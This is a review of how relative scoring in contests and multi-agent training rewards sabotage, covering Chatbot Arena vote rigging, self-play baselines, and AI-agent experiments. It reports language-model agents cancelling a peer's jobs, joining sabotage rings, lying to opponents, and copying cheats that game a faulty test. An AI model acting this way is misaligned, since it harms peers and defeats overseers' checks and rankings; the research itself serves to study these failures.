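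In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. They added 20,000 false votes. Voting only in the target model's own matches raised it by about 4 places on average, while voting strategically in every match raised it by about 10. In another test, the target model appeared in none of the new matches, but one version of the strategy still raised it from 92nd place to 87th, and another raised it to 86th.

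These tests assumed that the manipulator knew which models were playing. In a more realistic version with 25 models, a classifier had to identify the models from their answers, and was right about 80% of the time. The two strategies then gained about 5 and 3 places on average.

Defences were only partly effective. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from a simple strategy that abstained whenever the target was absent. Cleverer strategies vary their votes, so Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a clear favourite, but even the strictest filter left gains of 6 and 7 places.

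An agent in a training league has no such opportunity, because the game's rules determine the winner and the trainer records the result. But the ratings are connected in the same way. If one agent deliberately lost to another, the winner's rating would rise, and so would the rating of every agent with a good record against the winner.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

A program can win a game by exploiting the software that runs the match instead of playing well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a 1997 class contest at the University of Texas at Austin in which students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One student evolved a program that could request moves extremely far from the other marks. The program evolved to open with such a move and won many matches, because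 its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

The distant move resembles the harmful move among the four learners. It wastes a turn, which is a small disadvantage in ordinary play, but it makes the opponent lose the whole match. A score based on the quality of each move would discourage it. The organisers could also cancel any match in which a program crashes, but then a program about to lose could crash on purpose.

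In the programming game Core War, programs called warriors run in the same simulated memory and try to crash one another by overwriting instructions. The last one running wins. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate warriors. Each round, it evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, which stayed frozen.

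Their scoring rule divides N points among N warriors over a battle, sharing the points at each moment among the survivors only. If all survive, each earns 1. If a warrior crashes its only opponent halfway through, it earns 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. In a larger battle, a warrior that crashes one of ten opponents at the start takes 1 point from that opponent but gains only 0.1, because the ten survivors split the point equally. This is the familiar factor of 1/(N − 1), but here it appears in the warrior's own score, before any comparison with the others.

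In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against each of 294 human-written programs separately. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of the 294. But the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them, so most had evolved to exploit one particular opponent.

Training against a series of champions produced better all-round warriors. On average over 96 runs, warriors could beat or tie a larger share of unfamiliar human-written programs with each round. One warrior beat 80% of them. Training against ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the evolved warriors by 77%. Separate runs converged on similar behaviour but not similar code, which suggests that they were finding strategies that work generally and not just tricks against their own ancestors.

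### Easy draws

Players that evolve or learn together can also fail in the opposite way, by settling into a draw. Researchers sometimes call this collusion, although it requires no agreement or communication between the players.

Self-play can stall because every alternative to the current strategy is worse at first. Suppose two weak players always follow the same opening and draw, for a reward of 0. A new opening would be stronger with practice, but an unpractised player who tries it wins 10% of the time, loses 40% and draws the rest. Its average reward is −0.3, so training makes the new opening rarer. While both players keep to the old opening, every match is a draw and the updates reinforce nothing. Vinyals and colleagues describe the same obstacle in StarCraft, where an agent that has mastered ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft. They used records of human games to keep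 agents trying such alternatives.

The scoring rule can reduce the incentive to attack. In a Core War battle between two warriors, each scores 1 point if they leave each other alone. An early attack that always ends with one of them crashing gives the attacker about 2 points if it succeeds and about 0 if it fails, so attacking raises its expected score only if it succeeds more than half the time. If the trainer instead gave full marks for not losing, a warrior would gain nothing by attacking an opponent that left it alone.

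An exploiter can stop players from settling for easy draws, because it trains against the players that do so and gets no reward for a draw. If it finds a way to win, the main agent has to learn to counter that strategy. But an exploiter can also get stuck drawing if every alternative loses at first, which is one reason to restart it from varied human play.

The average win rate within the population is always 50%, so it can't reveal the problem. Elo can miss related failures, such as agents forgetting how to beat some of their old opponents. In a smaller AlphaStar experiment without exploiters, agents that played only their current selves reached a rating of 1519, while agents that also played past versions reached 1540. But the first group's win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the second group.

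### Self-play with language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having one model play both sides of three games: noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a simple negotiation. The winner received a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or each received 0 for a draw. In these games the two rewards always sum to zero, so crediting each side with the total, as α = +1 would require, would teach the model nothing. Each side has to be credited only with its own result.

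Subtracting the average reward of the two players would make no difference either, since that average is also zero. But one side may be more likely to win. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses wins 60% of the time and loses 20%, for an average reward of +0.4, while the second player averages −0.4. Without a correction, training would reinforce many of the first player's moves merely because it moved first. Liu and colleagues used a separate running average for each role in each game as the baseline. A win, worth +1, then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When they left out these baselines, the model almost stopped writing down its reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

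With the baselines, game training improved reasoning on tasks unrelated to the games. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%. The gains were smaller for models with more previous training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

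The team also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini opponent | Self-play model's win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the model's rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that it was exploiting a static opponent instead of continuing to learn. The win rates alone don't show this, because better general play would also raise the win rate against Gemini, and a model that had stopped improving could also have a self-play win rate near 50%. The reasoning tests are better evidence, since models trained against fixed opponents gained less on them than the self-play model did.

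After self-play, the 4-billion-parameter model also did better against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its average win rate across six games, three of them new to it, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. However, an instruction-tuned model without any game training reached 57.6%, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to follow instructions and give valid moves. All these tests measure ability, not whether a model trained to win would also compete in settings where it should cooperate.

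## Language-model agents that share an episode

Language-model agents that work side by side may write parts of one program or answer requests from one queue, and each can affect how well the others do. Unlike opponents in chess or StarCraft, they usually aren't supposed to make each other lose. Whether an agent gains from a teammate's failure depends on which scores the trainer compares.

### Comparing agents and comparing teams

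Suppose agents A, B and C write separate parts of a program in a shared workspace, and each earns a point for every test its part passes. Normally each earns six points. In one episode, A keeps the shared test server busy with pointless jobs. As a result, A earns five points, B earns two and C still earns six.

One design normalizes rewards across the agents in the episode. The mean falls from 6 to 4.33, so A's advantage rises from 0 to +0.67, or to +0.39 after dividing by the standard deviation. Training therefore makes A's behaviour more likely, even though the team's total falls from 18 points to 13.

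The other design gives the whole team one reward and compares it with the rewards of other teams that tried the same task in separate episodes. If three other teams earned 18 points each, the mean across all four teams is 16.75 and A's team has an advantage of −3.75. All its members receive this advantage, including B, which did nothing wrong. But B's ordinary actions also occur in the other three teams, where they have an advantage of +1.25 each, so the effects on those actions cancel and only blocking the server is still penalized.

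A trainer could also compare A's score with the scores A's counterparts earned in the other episodes. The table shows how much A's move changes its lead over the mean score of the comparison group, not counting A or its team. The last column assumes that A gains a point by blocking the server instead of losing one.

| What the trainer compares | α | A loses 1, B loses 4 | A gains 1, B loses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
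| Agents within the episode | −1/2 | +1 | +3 |
| A's own score across episodes | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Team totals across episodes | +1 | −5 | −3 |

Only the team comparison discourages both the spiteful move and the selfish one. Comparing A's own scores across episodes removes the reward for spite but not for selfishness, just as a quail compared with birds from many cages still gained by eating its cage-mates' food.

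### What published methods compare

The training method s³, which Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) introduced in *s3*, compares whole teams. A team is several copies of one small model, four during training. Each works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send messages and when to read them. The team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one member reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. Eight teams attempt each problem independently. The trainer standardizes the eight team rewards as GRPO does and gives each team's result to every token that any of its members wrote. The teams never meet, so the comparison is as harmless here as it is for separate mathematics answers.

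*Dr. MAS*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), normalizes advantages "per agent", but it does not compare teammates with each other. Agents with different roles, such as a planner and a searcher, produce one trajectory together and receive one shared reward. The searcher's baseline is the mean of these shared rewards across trajectories, with each reward counted once for every step the searcher took in that trajectory.

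Normalizing each agent's rewards over its own steps is meant to steady the updates. Suppose three of four trajectories succeed, and the searcher acts once in each success but three times in the failure. The mean reward over all trajectories is 0.75, which gives the searcher an advantage of +0.58 in each success and −1.73 in the failure. The mean over its own six steps is 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Across those steps, the average squared advantage is 1.67 with the common baseline and 1 with the searcher's own. Feng and colleagues report that the change largely eliminated sudden jumps in update size. Average accuracy was 5.6% higher than with ordinary GRPO on mathematics and 15.2% higher on search tasks.

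Some methods do put teammates' separate scores into one baseline. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026), a second model, called a coach, scores every action of three agents that work in sequence. The trainer then normalizes the scores across all agents and problems in the batch. In the mathematics experiments, a batch held 32 problems and therefore at least 96 actions. If one agent lowered a teammate's score by 4 points, the common mean would fall by about 0.04 at most, so the agent would benefit only if it lost almost none of its own score by doing so. The coach also tries to identify which agent caused a failure. If one agent fails to save a file that the next one needs, the coach gives the low score to the first.

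In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) compare agents within one contest. Copies of a model repeatedly revise documents to rank highly for a search query, and training favours the top document of each round over the bottom one. An agent can edit only its own text, and the main ranking functions score each document separately, so it can't lower a rival's score within a round. It could publish a misleading revision for rivals to copy later, but training doesn't reward this because each training pair reflects only one round's ranking.

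### Selfishness without relative scores

Cooperation can break down even when rewards don't compare agents with their teammates. In one s³ task, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete list in order. Four agents succeeded 93% of the time with the team reward, but only 13% of the time when each was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. An agent that sends its number uses tokens and helps only its teammates, so more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually stopped sending their own.

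In a second task, agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Individual and team rewards worked about equally well, because a teammate's report helps an agent earn its own reward. Each condition had only one training run, but the difference between the two tasks is consistent with the agents' incentives.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied such conflicts in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the two actions. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got nothing. In the second game, players divided hats, books and balls, and both knew how much each item was worth to each player. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they divided ten coins. Each coin was worth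 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player saw only a private clue. Each player sent one message and then stated how many coins it wanted.

The pair earns 100 points in a round if the player who values the coins more gets all ten, but 55 if both demand everything and get five each. Which player values them more changes between rounds, so if the one who values them less always gave way, each player's average would rise from 27.5 to 50 points per round.

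Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in every game when trained with a multi-agent form of GRPO, in which one model played both sides. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their clues and then demanded all the coins. In an experiment with only one run, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained against a fixed GPT-5 nano and began to exploit it after about 150 steps, sometimes by lying about its clue.

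The baseline did not cause this greed. The trainer compared a player's return with that player's average return in other games, never with the opponent's return, so α was 0. All the games in a comparison used the same random seed, so they had the same sequence of clues or item values. This removes the noise from lucky deals and the need for a separate value-predicting network, but does not change the incentives.

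Players rewarded with the sum of both returns (α = +1) had the opposite weakness. They earned the maximum with each other, but greedy players took everything from them. A team reward works in s³ because every member is trained on it, but it doesn't protect a cooperative agent from outsiders.

### Cooperation that depends on the opponent

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the opponent's interests into account. It replaces a player's advantage at each step with

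own advantage + w × opponent's advantage

where w is proportional to the discounted sum of the player's own earlier advantages. In effect, α changes with the history of the game. With the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, a past sum of +2 gives w = 0.9, so training reinforces actions that benefit the opponent. A past sum of −2 gives w = −0.9, and training reinforces actions that hurt it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the model learned tit-for-tat. It cooperated until its opponent defected, and resumed cooperating once the opponent cooperated again. In the game with hats and books, it reached 86% of the benefit of full cooperation, but a single defection could end cooperation for good. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight runs learned to maximize joint payoffs. New models trained against these six with ordinary GRPO learned to cooperate, because exploiting a partner that retaliates did not increase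 their reward.

An agent that retaliates here is deliberately harming another player. This protects the agent and makes cooperation worthwhile for others, but it also means training sometimes rewards the agent for lowering another player's score.

### When separate rollouts affect one another

Comparing rewards across separate episodes is safe only if the episodes cannot affect one another, and a software error can break that separation. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) gives each rollout its own workspace because rollouts sharing a path could overwrite each other's edits or corrupt the files that determine their rewards. *AMBER* (2026) gives each rollout its own browser session and copies of websites because some of its tasks permanently change a site. GRPO is particularly exposed to such errors because it compares attempts at the same task, which are the most likely to open the same file.

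Caches, which store results for reuse, are another route. Tool calls took 7% to 43% of rollout time in the tests of *TVCache*, so reusing earlier results can save time. But a simple cache does not account for what each rollout has changed, and about 27% of the results it returned were wrong. Traces can also pass through the public web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses test runs at Anthropic in which some commercial sites turned the agents' search queries into permanent pages that later runs could find.

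These sources describe accidents rather than sabotage. Errors that affect rollouts at random only add noise. But a rollout would have an incentive to sabotage a rival if its own actions determined whether the rival's file survived, because under GRPO the loss of that file would count in the rollout's favour.

Agents can also lose their independence by imitating one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. In the main experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat in nearly every case, 59 of the 172 agents who saw it still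 cheated.

In these experiments, agents that read each other's work stopped being independent samples. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agent sabotaged another, and copying a cheat helped agents pass. The agents did not compete for rank, and the models' weights never changed.

Suppose a trainer rewards passing the faulty test, and one agent's cheat leads all its teammates to cheat. Comparing rewards within the team would give no update, because the rewards are equal. But the team would score higher than honest teams in other episodes, so a team-relative advantage would reinforce both the cheat and the message that spread it. Comparing teams removes the incentive to sabotage a teammate, but it also rewards teammates for sharing any trick that gets past the checker.

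The influence did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

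### Agents told that they are competing

A prompt can tell a model that its pay depends on its rivals, without any training. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of a model prepare separate software releases on shared machines. Each could cancel the other's jobs but was assigned only its own. With scores S for the agent and S′ for its peer, the stated reward was

(1 − λ) × S + λ × (50 + (S − S′)/2)

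The agent's reward depends only on its own score when λ = 0, and only on the difference between the two agents' scores when λ = 1. At λ = 1, reducing the peer's score from 100 to 0 therefore raises the agent's reward by 50 points.

Kanchi varied the reward, whether the prompt listed interfering with the peer as a possible action, and whether it stated the effect of interfering. The tool for interfering was always available, but when the prompt didn't list the action, none of three models interfered in any of 624 episodes. The table gives the number of episodes with interference, out of 52, when the prompt listed the action.

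| Reward and prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

This is fairly direct evidence that some models will harm a peer when relative rewards make it worthwhile. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes and mostly objected to the harm. The test doesn't measure spite, in which an agent accepts a loss to harm another, because the agent that started behind never finished its own release in any condition.

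Group loyalty can affect agents' behavior more than the stated incentive. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated peer review with agents that could sabotage rivals' papers. Some agents belonged to rings whose members helped each other. DeepSeek agents outside the rings used 12% to 20% of their chances to sabotage, while ring members used 75% to 80%. Ring members told to count only their own papers still sabotaged 39% of the time, compared with 12% for outsiders. A simple numerical agent with the same goal showed no such difference between members and outsiders.

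Competition can also worsen behaviour even when agents have no means of sabotage. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told models that only one could win and that losers would be removed from the platform. On open research questions, a score for boasting, inflammatory language and personal attacks rose from 0.25 to 1.15, while a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The experiment combined competition with the threat of removal, so its results don't show how much of the change was due to ranking.

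Models may fail to help each other even when told to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed ten copies of a model to maximize their total revenue. Agents needed information from each other and could send it for free. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the possible tasks. It completed 95% when software answered every request automatically, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, so the agents were withholding information. Hiding the agents' relative standings helped some models but not others, so unhelpful behaviour in a shared environment isn't by itself evidence that a model is competing.

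### Could relative selection create a lasting motive?

A model that harms a peer because the prompt offers a reward may stop when the reward is removed, but spite, a wish to harm others for its own sake, could persist. Macé and colleagues fear that selecting the highest-scoring agent could produce such spite. They expect it to last longer than most learned behaviour, because capable agents would tend to protect their preferences from change. A spiteful agent would also be readier to risk a destructive conflict, since it would count the other side's losses as a gain.

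They describe other routes to the same motive. A reputation for accepting losses can make opponents give in, so training might favour agents that really are willing to accept them. Models might also copy vengeful people, or punishment that began as a deterrent might become an end in itself. If training settles on a strategy that never forgives a defection, and nobody defects, the punishment is never carried out and training can't correct its harshness. The unforgiving strategy that Advantage Alignment found in the game with hats and books is close to this case.

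Besides selecting on absolute performance, Macé and colleagues suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others and searching for situations that provoke spite, so that trainers can penalize it. They would also filter spiteful examples out of human demonstrations and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Replacing these games could weaken agents' reasoning if self-play improves it in ways that other tasks don't. Developers would also need to distinguish spite from justified punishment, which even an agent without spite might need to carry out. Rivals might offer worse deals to an agent they consider less vengeful, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

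Macé and colleagues are unsure whether the remedies would work. If early training has lasting effects, developers would have to predict both which motives it produces and how these later combine into goals. If it doesn't, a less competitive objective would help only if the model's goals came to resemble that objective. They call the connection between training environments and the goals of a misaligned system "very unclear", and they favour work on spite partly because some of the remedies may be easy to implement.

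The existing experiments suggest that behaviour follows the payoffs fairly closely. Training with ordinary GRPO led one model to exploit GPT-5 nano and others to cooperate with partners that retaliated. In Kanchi's test, the three models never interfered when they were rewarded for their own result and the prompt did not state the effect of interfering, even when it listed the action. If the models had a general wish to harm peers, they should have interfered at least occasionally. However, El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training models to win over audiences produced misaligned behaviour even when they were instructed to stay truthful. This shows that competitive training can override an instruction, but it does not show a wish to harm competitors.

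None of these experiments trained a model by relative selection in a shared environment and then tested it where harming others no longer increased its reward. The two-copy comparison proposed for training on mathematics problems would also work here. One copy would be trained on rewards normalized across the agents in each episode, and the other on its own scores compared across episodes. Both could then be tested on Kanchi's release pipeline, with rewards based only on each copy's own result and a small penalty for interfering.

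## Contests between submitted strategies

Some contests pit programs written by people against each other, with no training involved. The best known are the two iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the 1980s. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the second. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Piche and colleagues used the same payoffs for language models. In a round robin, every program plays every other, typically for 200 rounds, and the highest total wins.

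Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It can never outscore its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won because it scored well against many opponents and Axelrod ranked strategies by total points rather than by matches won.

### When a blow to an opponent pays

Prizes and prestige usually depend only on rank, even when total points determine the rank. This gives entrants an incentive to harm an opponent whenever doing so loses them few or no points, as Oesterheld describes for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

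Oesterheld guesses that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma offers few chances to hurt an opponent a lot while losing little, and a calculation supports this. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 600 points each over 200 rounds. If one of them defected in every round instead, it would earn 204 and its opponent 199. The defector would lose 396 points to lower its opponent's score by 401, which would win a contest between two entrants but badly hurt its chances in a larger one.

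The exception is a large field with only two serious contenders. Suppose two of 40 entrants would finish with 22,000 points each and nobody else would get above 21,000. If one leader defects throughout its match with the other, it finishes with 21,604 points and its rival with 21,599, so it wins outright. But it has to recognise the rival, because it could lose more than 15,000 points by defecting against all 39 opponents.

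Paying entrants by the point would remove the incentive, but Oesterheld considers this impractical. Organisers would be paying people just for entering, and an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law. Organisers also can't control prestige, which tends to go to the top-ranked entrants.

### The Southampton team

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton showed that programs can recognise each other through their moves alone. The team won a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. The tournament let researchers enter several programs and added noise that sometimes reversed a program's move. The university's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* describes the winning solution as letting programs collude instead of competing.

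*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes an entry of four teams of 28 programs, each with one leader. Every member opened with a prearranged sequence of moves that identified it to the others. Ordinary members then cooperated with each other, defected against outsiders, and kept cooperating with their leader while it defected against them. The four leaders used two different strategies against everyone else, and one that played tit-for-tat won the tournament with 13% more points than the best competitor.

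Noise could garble the opening sequence. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs that each play a three-move code will both play it correctly only 53% of the time. Rogers and colleagues therefore borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications. A 15-move code that tolerates three errors raised the chance of mutual recognition to 89%. They used this code in the 2005 contest, which limited each institution to 20 programs, and again won the noisy event, this time by 5%.

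They also measured the team's effect in simulations with 18 other strategies and 10% noise, using a leader that played tit-for-tat against outsiders. The table gives average points per round.

| Team size | Leader | Ordinary members | Best outsider | Tit-for-tat outside the team | Team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team | – | – | 2.41 | 2.25 | – |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.21 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.17 | 86% |
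| 5 | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 2.10 | 96% |

With five team members, the leader finished 0.47 points ahead of the ordinary tit-for-tat program, which had lost 0.14 points because of the team. That loss accounts for roughly 30% of the lead, and the leader's gains account for the rest.

The members' defection against outsiders was not spite in the sense of harming others at a loss to themselves, because noise disrupts cooperation so often that, without any team, a program that always defected outscored tit-for-tat. Members instead sacrificed points by letting the leader exploit them. In each such round the leader gets 5 points and the member none, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 6 in total. This arrangement would therefore hurt an entrant rewarded for the combined points of all its programs, and it helps only because the prize goes to the best single program.

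*Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra*, by Slany and Kienreich, describes another set of strategies that worked as a team in the 2004 and 2005 contests. Organisers may not be able to stop such teams by eliminating low scorers. In the noisy game, teams of three or more won every time even when Rogers and colleagues removed the program with the lowest cumulative score after each round robin. Members lost points by letting their leader exploit them, but they gained more from reliable cooperation with each other.

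### Two separate pools

Oesterheld proposes a different format, in which no entrant is ranked against anyone it plays.

1. The organiser splits the entrants at random into pools A and B.
2. Every entrant in A plays every entrant in B, and there are no matches within a pool.
3. The organiser ranks the entrants in A by their points against B, and those in B by their points against A.

Suppose four entrants normally earn fixed scores in every match: 11 points for B1, 10 for A1, 9 for A2 and 8 for B2. When A1 meets B1, A1 can make the harmful move from the first example, which lowers A1's score by 1 point and B1's by 8.

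| Entrant | Round robin, no harm | Round robin, A1 harms B1 | Two pools, no harm | Two pools, A1 harms B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 29 | 20 | 19 |
| A2 | 27 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| B1 | 33 | 25 | 22 | 14 |
| B2 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 16 |

In the round robin, the move lifts A1 from second place to first. With two pools, it only shrinks A1's lead over A2. It still harms B1, which loses first place in its pool to B2, but A1 gains nothing from this. If the move did not lower A1's own score, A1 would neither gain nor lose by making it, so the two-pool format removes the reward for such harm without penalising it.

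In the terms used for GRPO, the split raises α from a negative value to zero, because an entrant never plays against the entrants it is compared with. Comparing firms with those in other markets raises α only part of the way, because some comparators remain in the firm's own market. The result for the split depends on programs having no memory of earlier matches. Otherwise, A1 could provoke B1 into treating A2 badly.

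A random split would not stop a team like Southampton's, because members in pool B would still help a leader in pool A and defect against the leader's rivals there. The organiser could prevent this by putting all of an entrant's programs in the same pool, where they would never meet their leader or its rivals for the prize. Allies who entered under separate names could still end up in different pools.

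The format also gives less information about each entrant. With 40 entrants, each meets 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes its average score about 40% noisier if the opponents are a random sample. The choice of opponents matters a great deal in this game. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) examined more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found that success depends heavily on adapting to different opponents. An organiser could recover some of the lost information by making several random splits and awarding a separate prize for each, but combining the results into one ranking would bring back the incentive to harm opponents.

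Outsiders can also restore the incentive to harm opponents by producing unofficial rankings that entrants care about. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can run a full round robin and announce an overall winner. If the organiser publishes only the scores, people may compare the two pool winners, and that comparison is fairly sound when there are many entrants.

Oesterheld considers publishing each score only as a distance from the pool's best. But both pools may contain the same simple program, such as one that always defects, and a reader could use its scores to align the two scales. Publishing only the order would prevent this, but it would hide how close the runners-up came. A close second place would then earn less recognition, which could further encourage the risky strategies that ranking already tends to favour.

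### Effort and sabotage among people

Economists have studied the same incentive in promotions, sports and other contests between people. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey this work. In their basic model, each contestant chooses how much effort to put into their own performance and how much sabotage to direct at each rival. The contestant's expected payoff is

w + pΔ − c

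where w is the loser's prize, Δ the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, p the chance of winning, and c the cost of the contestant's effort and sabotage. The chance p rises with a contestant's own effort and sabotage and falls with the sabotage they suffer. A contestant keeps adding sabotage until the last bit raises pΔ by exactly as much as it raises c.

Suppose that withholding a document from a colleague raises an employee's chance of promotion by 2 percentage points, and that the employee would need £15 to make up for the risk and discomfort. Withholding the document is worthwhile if promotion is worth £1,000, because the expected gain is £20, but not if promotion is worth £500, because the expected gain is then only £10. Shrinking the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards therefore reduces sabotage, but it also weakens the incentive to work hard.

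Adding contestants can reduce sabotage without reducing the prize. Extra effort improves a contestant's chances against every rival, whereas sabotaging one rival also benefits all the others. This dilution protects large groups when a harmful move affects a single comparator, but it disappears if one act harms all rivals at once. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment with this second kind of sabotage, in which the number of contestants had no effect on sabotage. A passage that disparages all other answers to a judge also harms every rival at once.

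If only first place is rewarded, sabotage should concentrate on the strongest rival. A contestant who expects one opponent to beat everyone else gains nothing by weakening the others. Most of the evidence that Chowdhury and Gürtler review fits this prediction. In three-person experiments, participants sabotaged the leader most, and in judo world championships, higher-ranked fighters faced more illegal defensive moves. Targeting leaders also discourages people from doing well early on. When experimenters hid the interim scores, early effort recovered.

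Which rival a contestant gains most from sabotaging depends on the prize rule. If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins, the weakest rival is the most attractive target, because each contestant needs someone else to come last. In a contest with several stages, contestants may also try to eliminate weak rivals early. A reward for distance from the mean, as in GRPO, gives contestants no reason to prefer one target over another, since taking a point from any comparator lowers the mean by the same amount.

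### How sabotage can select the less able

A contest meant to find the strongest contestants can fail to do so if their rivals concentrate sabotage on them. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) analyses contests with one prize and at least three contestants who know each other's abilities. In the model, sabotage subtracts from a rival's output, and luck also affects the result.

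In the simplest version, each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, and the effort sabotage takes depends only on a contestant's total. If everyone sabotages every rival and one contestant is more likely to win than another, each of the others can improve their own chances by moving a little sabotage from the weaker one to the stronger one, with no extra effort. Such shifts stop being worthwhile only when all n contestants have the same chance of winning, 1/n, as in a lottery.

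Sabotage can equalise the chances of winning even when abilities differ substantially. In one of Münster's examples, two able contestants face one for whom the same effort and sabotage cost more. All three win a third of the time as long as the weaker contestant's costs are no more than 2.5 times as high. If the difference is larger, nobody sabotages the weaker contestant, and the able ones keep some advantage. Sabotage is less attractive when there are many contestants, so it equalises the chances over a smaller range of abilities.

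Equal chances of winning don't in themselves favour the less able, but they affect who enters. Suppose one of three contestants is weaker and has costs twice as high as the other two for the same effort. In equilibrium, the able contestants work so much harder that each spends twice as much as the weaker one, for the same one-in-three chance. With a prize of 90, each contestant's expected winnings are 30. If the weaker contestant spends 10 and each able one spends 20, their expected payoffs are 20 and 10. An able contestant with an alternative worth 15 would do better to stay out. Münster concludes that the contest may then be certain to select one of the less able.

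Besides relative scoring, this result requires that contestants know who is strong, can aim at them, and can choose whether to take part. People who submit programs to a contest choose whether to enter, unlike the rollouts in a GRPO group.

### A laboratory test

Sabotage is hard to observe in workplaces because people hide it, so Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009, *Sabotage in Tournaments*) studied it in a laboratory with 336 students. In each group, one student acted as employer and offered a pay scheme to three others, who then chose their levels of effort and sabotage. Each unit of sabotage reduced the output of both rivals by one unit. Luck could also raise or lower output by up to 60 units, and whoever produced the most won the higher prize. Groups stayed together for 30 rounds.

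Both effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap, though less than the model predicts for people who care only about money.

| Change for each extra unit of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Output | 0.125 | 0.030 |

Each unit of sabotage hit two rivals, so sabotage destroyed about three-quarters of the output that the extra effort would have produced. The employers chose the gaps themselves, so some of the relationship could reflect how groups were already behaving, but its direction agrees with the theory.

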